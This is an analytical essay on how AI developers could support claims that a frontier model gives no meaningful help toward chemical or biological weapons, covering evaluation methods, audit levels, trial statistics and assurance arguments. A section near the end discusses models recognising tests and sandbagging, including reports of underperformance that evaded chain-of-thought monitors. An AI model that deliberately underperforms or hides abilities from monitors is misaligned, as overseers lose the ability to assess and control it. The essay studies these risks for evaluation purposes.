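EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) combines the severity of an attack with how difficult it would be. Manufacturers identify what needs protection and how someone could reach it, then assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Where necessary, they test the protections as an attacker would. After the aircraft enters service, they also have to assess threats they had not foreseen, because an attack can become easier without any change to the aircraft.

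The graduate claim already contains a rough measure of difficulty: four weeks, a biology degree and $100,000 of further training. A developer could make similar claims for stronger attackers, but its confidence would probably fall as the attackers' resources grow.

Aviation's security standards cover *unauthorized* interaction, such as malware reaching an aircraft's computers, and a manufacturer can respond by isolating the computers. This approach fits the theft of a model's weights quite well. It fits misuse of a chatbot much less well, because a person who asks a chatbot about biology is usually an authorized customer. The harm would come from the model working as designed for someone who intends harm, and the developer can't isolate a product from its customers.

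### Arguing from how the model was built

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without the work that normally goes into it. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when development starts and update it until they retire the system. In frontier AI, they argue, the case mostly comes after development and rests on tests in which nothing bad happened. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

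In their own example, the top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It depends on controlling two hazards, CBRN capability and deceptive alignment, and for each they want evidence from development, deployment and the time after release. Their basic analysis of CBRN capability goes like this:

1. The capability comes from training data that include relevant material, which the developer cannot remove completely because there is too much data.
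2. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers. This works imperfectly.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. A named person decides whether to accept the risk that remains, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users.

This would make a useful record, but only the work on the data is relevant to a claim that the model lacks the capability. The training in steps 2 and 3 belongs with the safeguards.

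Evidence from development could still help a great deal with the graduate claim. If the developer filtered the training data, tested the model at several points during training and recorded why it stopped where it did, an assessor would have grounds for some confidence before seeing the final test, and more reason to believe a low score.

Careful decisions during training deserve some credit, but less than they would in aircraft design. An engineer who chooses a stronger bolt knows how it will affect the wing, whereas a developer who removes a set of documents doesn't know what the model can work out from the rest.

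### What capability levels grade

Feakins and colleagues also see a "potential analogue" to safety integrity levels in Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Engineers in the process industries derive a safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, by assessing a risk and deciding how much a protective system must reduce it. Suppose a chemical plant would have a serious accident about once in 20 years without protection, and its owners will accept one in 40,000 years. The protection must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, which corresponds to level 3.

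The analogy holds for part of the process:

| Question | Process industries | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the thing itself? | Risk assessment | Capability threshold |
| How much protection does it need? | Target risk reduction | Required safeguards |
| How rigorously must people design and check the work? | Methods that depend on the integrity level | Mostly the developer's own judgment |

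A capability level describes the model, not how thoroughly it was tested. Two developers could place their models at the same level, one after a year of trials and the other after an afternoon of multiple-choice questions. Developers also have no attack rate from which to calculate a factor like 2,000.

Using a model's capability level to set the rigour of its testing would also be circular, because the developer learns the level from the tests. The developer can avoid this by basing the rigour on the threshold in the claim. Anyone claiming that a model is below the threshold for pandemic weapons would then have to do the same demanding work, whatever they expect to find.

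Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels and recommend research into industry standards for the hazards that each capability level covers. Such standards could fill the bottom row of the table.

### Assurance levels for outside audits

Brundage and colleagues come closer to grading the checking itself. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers:

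| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with classifiers on or off | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
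| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors must be more independent at higher assurance levels. At AAL-1, a small team can do the audit after an ordinary declaration of conflicts of interest. By AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to fund the audit, and an oversight body can inspect the auditors' work.

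In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. AAL-1 is a poor fit for claims that a model lacks a capability, because the model could have an ability that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. A finding of "no evidence" after three weeks of queries is a fair description of those three weeks, but it is little guide to what a patient attacker could get from the model.

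In practice, a level in the paper works mostly as an assurance level, since it determines the access, methods and independence of an audit before anyone knows the result. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The paper makes a level sound more like a confidence rating by saying that it "describes how confident the auditor is".

The upper levels are largely about catching a company that lies, but honest developers can also be wrong about biology. An AAL-4 audit might prove that a company ran its test on the right model and reported every result, even if the test left out the hardest part of making a weapon. A CBRN scale therefore needs requirements for the quality of the test as well as the honesty of the company.

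### What the EU code requires

The July 2025 code of practice is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Developers who sign it must say in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For CBRN risks, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They can proceed only if they find the risk acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

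The margin has to account for three kinds of uncertainty. The model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, the assessment may be wrong, for example because of poor elicitation, and the safeguards may fail. The code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which would require developers to check how often their past verdicts held up.

It gives no figure for the margin. Suppose a developer's tier begins where graduates complete 20% of the tasks, and better elicitation has tended to raise scores by half within a year of release. The developer should accept a score of no more than about 13%, because that could rise to 20%. Anthropic's original policy had a broadly similar fixed buffer, which the company later dropped.

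The requirement that a claim be "measurable" is hard to meet for some thresholds. Evaluators can measure the share of tasks that graduates complete, but it is much less clear how they would measure whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a scarce expert, as in Anthropic's upper threshold.

The code also sets minimum conditions for the tests. Evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the developer has searched for them and found none, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. To qualify as similarly safe or safer, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight tests, apart from immaterial differences, and the developer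 must know of no other reason to expect more risk. If the reference model later stops qualifying as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or put the new model through the full process.

This shortcut saves specialists' time for the models that need it. The code calls for state-of-the-art methods and for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, but it has no graded scale of rigour, so each developer works out what that means for a particular claim.

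### An illustrative scale

The author devised the scale below, and no regulator or developer uses it. The worst consequence if the claim is false sets the starting level. The level goes down one step, never more, if independent safeguards or outside controls would probably stop the attack and somebody has tested them. It goes up one step, to a maximum of 4, if the developer publishes the weights, because the developer then can't withdraw the model. The level doesn't depend on how rare attackers are. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

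| Level | Worst consequence if the claim is false | Required evidence | Required independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few deaths in one place | A fully specified claim; automated tests with safeguards off | A reviewer from outside the team that built the model |
| 2 | Dozens or hundreds of deaths in one place | Pass marks set before testing; specialists try to get dangerous help, using tools and further training | A separate team runs the tests; an outside specialist reviews the list of routes |
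| 3 | Thousands of deaths, without further spread | A controlled trial with people; records of training data and development decisions; a stated safety margin | Outside evaluators design and run some tests on the version without safeguards |
| 4 | Harm that can spread without a natural limit | Two lines of evidence that don't share a list of routes, including evidence of what the model has learned as well as how it performs | Two outside teams that the developer doesn't pay; a body that can refuse release |

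The graduate claim needs level 4 if it covers contagious agents. The developer could split off a separate claim about agents that don't spread, which would need only level 3. Level 3 work is expensive but possible today. Level 4 isn't yet possible, because researchers can't inspect a model's weights reliably enough to rule out an ability. Until they can, a developer should assume that a frontier model might help with contagious agents and rely on its safeguards.

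## Collecting evidence and calculating what it can support

A developer checking the graduate claim would probably start with exam questions, because a model can answer thousands of them in a day. Specialists need longer to question a model properly, realistic simulations of laboratory work are harder to build, and a trial with people takes months. The methods that take more time and effort come closer to what an attacker would have to do, but even the most demanding one leaves out much of what a real attack would involve.

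### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model solves practical virology problems, some of which include images. SecureBio ran it on several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and they scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with an expert baseline of about 22%. Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the same test. SecureBio excludes questions the model refuses, which is the right choice for a claim about ability.

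The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) can no longer help show that a frontier model lacks virology knowledge, because frontier models now score too high on it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. A low score could still support the claim that a small model lacks this knowledge, if the testers had tried hard to get a high one.

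OpenAI wrote a test to measure hands-on knowledge that a model can't look up. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how PhD scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changed any that came from publications, and set three questions on each about what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. The adjustment adds 15.1 points, which is more than the 12 points between the unadjusted score and the threshold, so a developer should decide how to count refusals before seeing any results.

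These tests don't show whether a person could use the answers. An expert wrote each question, so the question already describes the problem in the right terms. A novice in a lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognize a bad answer.

OpenAI has started using unpublished laboratory data, which a model can't have memorized, to test for its upper threshold. One test measures how well a model predicts the effect of small changes to a human protein. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. OpenAI set the threshold for this test at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting it was difficult. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.60 could help design a novel weapon, or that one scoring 0.40 couldn't.

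A low score can also come from a fault in the test. In a test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did. The model wasn't meant to have this information, but some interim versions inferred it from a variable name in the test software. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, far below the 30% threshold. If a single correct pick was enough, random guessing would have scored about 20%, so a score of zero would suggest a fault in the task or the scoring and would be poor evidence that the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

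Some of the newer tests are also small. Turner describes one for GPT-6.2 in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If each result gave one question and a model got 14 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45% to 83%. The problem with Anthropic's tests for its upper threshold is their age. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the verdict on Mythos 5.1, knew of no automated test for that threshold newer than May 2026.

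### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge what they got. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts in chemical and biological defense to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights like those a world-leading expert might have.

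The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Such a wide spread among three people can't all be due to the model. The third chemist may have asked worse questions, worked on a harder scenario, or known so much already that the answers added nothing. In that last case, the model could still help a novice a great deal.

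The red-teamers also found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others repeated them in later work. Estimating a novice's uplift from an expert's rating is therefore risky, because the estimate could be too high or too low.

Anthropic used larger teams to test Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, teams had 16 hours to work on a harmless research problem about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Sixteen people worked on each problem, and 13 in the virus group and 14 in the rare-earth group thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

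There was no group working without the model, so the apparent sevenfold speedup, from 15 working days to 16 hours, relies on the graders' guess of 15 days, and the participants were guessing as well. The low feasibility scores may partly reflect some teams' trouble with the software around the model, which a better interface might fix.

Red-teaming ends with an expert rating a plan. Nobody carries out the plan, so it is unknown how often plans with a given rating would work.

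### Simulated laboratory work

A simulation can test whether a model could carry out a plan. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Sequitur Research simulated a project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory, using three harmless organisms. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Turner, the model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once it started.

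A simulator includes only the mishaps its programmers anticipated and can miss errors that make real experiments fail, such as a mislabeled tube. This simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so its results apply more to a future automated laboratory than to a graduate working alone.

Other tests use real work that a model can do entirely on a computer. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model rebuilds published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached between 78% and 107% of the published performance, depending on the tool. The scoring is objective because the rebuilt tool's performance can be measured against the original's. Scoring a biological design without making it is harder. Anthropic plans to drop a design test because its automatic marking may reject approaches that would work and accept some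 that wouldn't.

Researchers can also have people do computer-based tasks with a model's help and compare them with a control group. Zhang and colleagues found that models made novices about four times as accurate in a study that allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

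This is an elicitation gap, a difference between what a model can do and what people get it to do. A trial with people in 2026 could therefore find little uplift from a model that would give a lot in 2027, once its users had learned to ask better questions.

For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran an uplift trial on virology protocols. Protocols from people with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 11.6 for those from people with only the internet. That is a large improvement, but a single critical failure may ruin an experiment, so it is unclear how many more protocols would have worked.

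### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in which novices did the laboratory work themselves. The research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

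Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions, nearly 24,000 scheduled hours across all participants. They worked on five tasks that measured basic laboratory skills. Three of these formed a core sequence that stood in for the work of making a virus but used harmless materials. The participants received goals and equipment but no instructions. The people who judged their samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

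| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to AI if AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had named the core sequence as their main outcome before the trial, and AI didn't help on that outcome. They found signs of a benefit for one task, growing cells. With all 153 people included, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02), but the difference in success rates was significant only after they excluded 25 people who had dropped out or missed sessions. Because the trial included several tasks and measured success on each in several ways, these results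 could still be due to chance.

Other analyses still point to a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it makes better use of the data.

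Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much AI helped. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Forty percent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, so a better-trained group might have benefited more from the same models.

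### How much uplift the trial could miss

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. Only nine participants completed it, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect.

The table uses the internet group's 6.6% as the true rate without AI. The first two rows are converted from Hong and colleagues' figures, and the third is a standard approximation using the same kind of test.

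| True success rate with AI | Compared with 6.6% | Chance of missing the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | About 1.9 times | 64% |
| 17.4% | About 2.7 times | 27% |
| 20% | About 3 times | About 20% |

If AI had nearly doubled a novice's chance of success, a trial of this size would more likely than not have found no significant difference. It would have missed even a tripling about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would have needed around 500 people.

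A trial that finds no significant difference may also be unable to rule out an important one. The graduate claim allows an uplift of at most 5 percentage points. In this trial the AI group did 1.4 points worse, but the 95% range for the true difference runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. Because that range includes uplifts above 5 points, the result wouldn't establish the graduate claim even if the participants, tasks and models had matched it exactly. If a model gave no help and the success rate without it was 6.6%, a developer would need about 600 people for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point uplift.

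The problem is worse when success is rarer. Suppose a model quadruples a novice's chance of success, from one in a thousand to four in a thousand. In a trial with 75 people in each group, there is a 69% chance that nobody in either group succeeds, in which case the developer would have spent months on a trial that gave no sign of the increase.

Easier tasks produce more successes and therefore better statistics, but they are less like making a weapon. Counting intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, seems a sensible compromise, though it assumes that someone who gets further in eight weeks would be more likely to finish in a year.

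The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The result applies to novices using models from mid-2025, and is weak evidence of what a skilled team could do with a model from late 2026.

Even with a perfect measurement of laboratory uplift, a developer would still have to guess its effect on the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. This is one of the few attempts to quantify that effect. But forecasters had also predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence, so their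 outbreak estimate, which no trial can check, should be treated with a lot of caution.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose that testers make n attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

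(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Under the statistical rule of three, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1% after 300 failed attempts. If 30 people each tried once with a 1% chance, there would be a 26% chance that at least one succeeded. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million failed attempts.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure:

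3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours ≈ 342,000 years.

Running a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of 115,000 years corresponds to one billion hours, which is too few for 95% confidence.

Two papers from 1993 explored this limit for software in aircraft and other critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical amount of testing could confirm such low failure rates. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others could outvote a faulty one. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the calculation assumes the versions fail independently, and confirming that would take as much testing as before. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini looked at other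 evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar systems. They thought it could add some confidence but not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

A language model developer doesn't necessarily need a bound of one in a billion. For a claim about novices, a bound of 1% might be useful if it were true, but the assumptions behind even that figure don't hold.

### Why the bound doesn't carry over to attackers

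Attempts by the same person are not independent. Suppose that 30 testers make ten attempts each. Someone who misunderstands how to use the model will probably fail all ten times, so the last nine add little. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of attempts per person and r is how strongly one person's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 300 attempts are then worth about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If every attempt by a person always ended the same way, there would really be only 30 attempts, and the bound would be 10%.

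The same flaw may also affect all 30 testers. If the developer gave them the same faulty search tool, their 300 failures might provide little more evidence than a single failure.

The bound also applies only to the population that the testers represent. Nobody has a list of future attackers from which to draw a random sample, so developers recruit undergraduates, or professionals who have clean records and time to take part. Some attackers will be less capable than these testers, but others will be more persistent, and the most capable attackers matter most. If one person in a thousand is unusually good at getting help from the model, a group of 300 testers has a 74% chance of including no such person.

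Better elicitation causes a more basic problem, because it changes what the testers are measuring. The p in the formula is the chance of success with a particular model, set of tools and prompting method. If somebody publishes a better prompting method the day after the tests, the 300 failures are still a valid bound on the old p, but the new method has its own p, which nobody has measured. Airplane software doesn't have this problem, because a newly published technique doesn't make it more likely to fail.

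A developer can still report the bound if it states what the bound covers, such as "300 attempts by 30 biology graduates, using these tools in March, without a success". Shortening this to "less than a 1% chance of misuse" makes a claim about attackers from a result that only describes the testers.

### Models that recognize tests or hold back

The calculation also assumes that the model performs as well as it can during testing. A model might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. It might also sandbag, which means deliberately giving wrong or mediocre answers to questions it could answer well. Sandbagging is harder to spot than a refusal because the model still gives an answer.

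Even a small chance of this puts a ceiling on what tests can show. In the earlier example, an assessor went from 50% to about 95% confidence that a model lacked an ability, because a capable model would have failed the test only 5% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a capable model would hold back. The probability that a capable model fails becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145,

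and the assessor's confidence rises only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.145) ≈ 87%.

More tests barely raise confidence if the model would hold back on all of them. Each further test makes it less likely that a capable model would fail them all while trying, but the 10% chance of sandbagging remains, so confidence can never exceed 1 / 1.1, or about 91%. To reach 99%, the assessor would need reason to think that the chance of sandbagging is no more than about 1%.

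There is evidence that current models could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, monitors that read its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before answering) didn't detect the underperformance. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests and was better at evading such monitors in some cases.

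GPT-6.2 Astra also scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the biology tests for OpenAI's lower threshold, and Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging. The lower scores are weak evidence of it, because small drops between versions are common and SecureBio found that the model had improved on some knowledge tests and got worse on others. OpenAI's monitoring results show that a model can hide underperformance when people tell it to, which is different from choosing to underperform, but they do mean that a clean chain of thought is no longer much reassurance.

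Anthropic saw a milder form of the problem in the version of Mythos 5.1 that it had trained not to refuse, which still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this didn't significantly affect its conclusions, which is plausible if the fraction was small. But testers can count only the underperformance they recognize, so the true fraction could be larger. In its August risk report, Anthropic says that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its argument about misalignment.

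Testers have several other ways to look for underperformance:

- They can look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard problems but fails easy ones, or scores below chance. A model that convincingly imitates a weaker one would leave no such pattern.
- They can compare many versions of the model from different stages of training and investigate any sudden drop.
- They can examine the model's internal activity for signs that it knows the right answer, though researchers can't yet do this reliably enough to rule an ability out.
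- They can train the model further on the tasks, rewarding correct answers. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had the ability already.

Further training seems the most useful method for supporting a claim that a model lacks a capability. The main drawback is that training may teach the model something new, so a high score afterward doesn't prove that the model was holding back. But an attacker who had the weights could do the same training, so for an open-weight model it hardly matters whether the capability was hidden or newly learned. If the model still fails after skilled people have trained it on the task, the negative result is much stronger.

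### What could serve as coverage

In aviation, developers measure structural coverage to find the parts of a program that their tests haven't reached. A language model has no such list of parts, so its developer would have to measure coverage of something else, most obviously the red team's list of routes to a weapon. For each step of each route, the developer could record in a table which tests measure it, with which kinds of user and which elicitation methods. The empty cells would show what nobody has tested.

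The grid can't show which routes are missing from the list, much as coverage of a program can't reveal a missing requirement. A developer could estimate this with a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams could likewise write lists of routes without consulting each other. If one team lists 40 routes, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

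40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the teams have found 46 routes, so about four are probably missing. If both teams went to the same schools and read the same papers, they would tend to find and miss the same routes, and the true number missing would be higher. The estimate is still better than none, and a small overlap between the lists would be a clear sign that many routes are missing.

Software engineers sometimes check their tests by planting mistakes in a program and counting how many the tests catch. Similarly, a developer could train copies of a model to have an obscure but harmless skill, train some of them to hide it, and give them to testers who don't know which copies are which. If the testers found the skill in all 60 such copies, the rule of three would put their miss rate at no more than 5%. The rule is better justified here because the developer can choose the skills at random.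 A planted skill may be easier to find than one the model learned in ordinary training, so the true miss rate could be higher. But if testers missed half of the planted skills, their report that a dangerous skill was absent would not be credible.

Independent verification is easier to arrange. In the Active Site trial, an outside statistician assigned people to groups, and the team registered its analysis plan before the investigators and analysts knew which participants had used AI. Representatives of two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, sat on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. These arrangements serve a similar purpose to DO-178C's requirement that someone other than the author check the work. SecureBio likewise chose its own methods for testing GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model.

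Separate testers are only partly independent if they use the same test. SecureBio helped to create the VCT and used it to assess OpenAI's models, and Anthropic uses it too. If the VCT leaves out a skill that matters, all three organizations will miss it. To check a VCT result independently, a developer would need someone who had written different questions from a different list of routes or, better, who had watched people try the work.

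## Turning the evidence into a stated confidence

Suppose the developer of the graduate claim has finished collecting its evidence: exam scores, specialists' ratings, a trial with people and a report from outside testers. Someone must now decide how much confidence the developer can state. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a method for this called Assurance 2.0, which they explain mainly with conventional systems such as flight control in mind. Assessors check the logic of the argument, weigh each piece of evidence and settle the doubts before they assign probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on part of a frontier AI safety case about cyberattacks.

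### Checking the logic

At each step of an Assurance 2.0 argument, the lower claims must together guarantee the claim above them. If they only make it likely, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the step is wrong or a claim is missing. For example, "the model gives no material help with routes A, B and C" guarantees "the model gives no material help with any route" only with the added claim "there are no other routes". Bloomfield and Rushby call such an added claim a side-claim, and writing it down gives reviewers something definite to challenge.

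In this case the challenge would probably succeed. In the earlier route-counting example, two teams found 46 routes and estimated that there were about 50, so "there are no other routes" is probably false. The developer could instead use the weaker side-claim that the model would help no more with a missing route than with the routes already tested. That might be true, but it is harder to support with evidence.

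Assessors also separate a measurement from the conclusion drawn from it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American warplanes in World War II. Planes returning from combat had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realized that the engines needed armor, rather than the fuselage, because planes hit in the engines were not coming back and so were missing from the data. For a language model, "it answered 30% of the questions correctly" is a measurement, and "it can't help a novice fix a failed experiment" is a conclusion that needs its own justification.

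### Weighing the evidence

Evidence is strong if it is much likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, expressed this as

weight = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)].

The table applies the ratio in the brackets to evidence from earlier sections, for an assessor who starts 50% confident. The calculation for the Active Site trial assumes that if AI made no difference, the trial had a 95% chance of finding no significant benefit.

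| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails a test after poor elicitation | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 56% |
| Model fails a test after thorough elicitation | 100% | 5% | 20 | 95% |
| Trial finds no benefit, where "false" means AI nearly doubles success | 95% | 64% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Trial finds no benefit, where "false" means AI triples success | 95% | 20% | 4.8 | 83% |

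On this measure, an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people is weaker evidence than one well-elicited test. The comparison is a little unfair, because the trial measured something much closer to real work. The 5% figure is also a guess, though planting harmless skills in copies of the model would help check it.

Assessors weigh the evidence separately because high confidence can come entirely from what they believed beforehand. Someone who was 95% sure that a small model was harmless, and is still 95% sure after testing it, has learned nothing from the test. The economist John Maynard Keynes's measure of this change is the logarithm of the ratio of confidence afterward to confidence before. Going from 50% to 90% scores 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". But going from 50% to complete certainty would score only 0.30, so Keynes's measure barely separates good evidence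 from perfect evidence. Good's measure separates them better, and using it also requires assessors to imagine that the claim is false.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several measures but set no pass mark for any. They also show mathematically why a second piece of evidence should differ in kind from the first. If a model has already failed 1,000 multiple-choice questions, an assessor would expect it to fail 1,000 more, and would learn more from a record of what the developer removed from the training data.

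### Settling the doubts

A logical argument with good evidence can still depend on something that everyone involved has overlooked, so Assurance 2.0 requires a deliberate search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, illustrated here for the graduate claim:

- Evidence against the claim itself, such as a graduate who completed the tasks because of the model.
- A problem with the evidence, such as testers who used an older version of the model.
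- A problem with the inference, such as a test of recall when the real difficulty is troubleshooting.

While a defeater is open, the claim it challenges and every claim above it count as unsupported. If the doubt is justified, the developer must change the argument or the model. If not, the developer records why, so that later reviewers don't have to repeat the work. A developer may also accept a small doubt as "residual" if its likelihood and worst consequence together fall below a set threshold. Small doubts can add up, so ten might be acceptable where 100 would not. For a claim about contagious agents, very few doubts would qualify as residual, because the worst consequence is so large.

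Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own arguments, since they usually want to release the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend assigning other people to argue against the case. They cite a missile defense system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should only return confidence to its earlier level or raise it above that level. Returning to the earlier level seems safer, because otherwise a developer could raise its confidence by inventing weak objections and answering them.

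Some doubts are hard to settle. Tests can't cover types of attack that nobody has thought of, so the cyber safety case relies on monitoring to catch them after release. But nobody can be sure that monitoring would recognize an unknown attack, and nobody can calculate the risk if it didn't. Unknown routes to a CBRN weapon raise the same difficulty.

### Two rules for combining probabilities

Suppose a claim follows if premises S₁ to Sₙ are all true. For two premises, the probability that both are true is

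P(S₁ and S₂) = P(S₁) × P(S₂, given S₁).

If the premises are independent, knowing S₁ doesn't change the probability of S₂. This gives the product rule:

confidence = P(S₁) × P(S₂) × … × P(Sₙ).

The sum-of-doubts rule starts from failure. The doubt in a premise is the probability that it is false, and the argument fails if at least one premise is false. The probability of that can't exceed the sum of the doubts, because the sum counts cases with two false premises twice. So

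confidence ≥ 1 − (doubt in S₁ + doubt in S₂ + … + doubt in Sₙ).

The sum-of-doubts bound doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues list it among the assumptions of both rules. The doubts add up exactly only if no two premises can be false together, whereas Barrett and colleagues write that independent failures are enough. If two independent premises each have a 0.9 probability of being true, the probability that both are true is 0.81, and the bound is 0.80. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, identify the bound as a standard result that also covers correlated claims. This makes it more useful than Barrett and colleagues suggest, because an assessor rarely knows how the premises are related.

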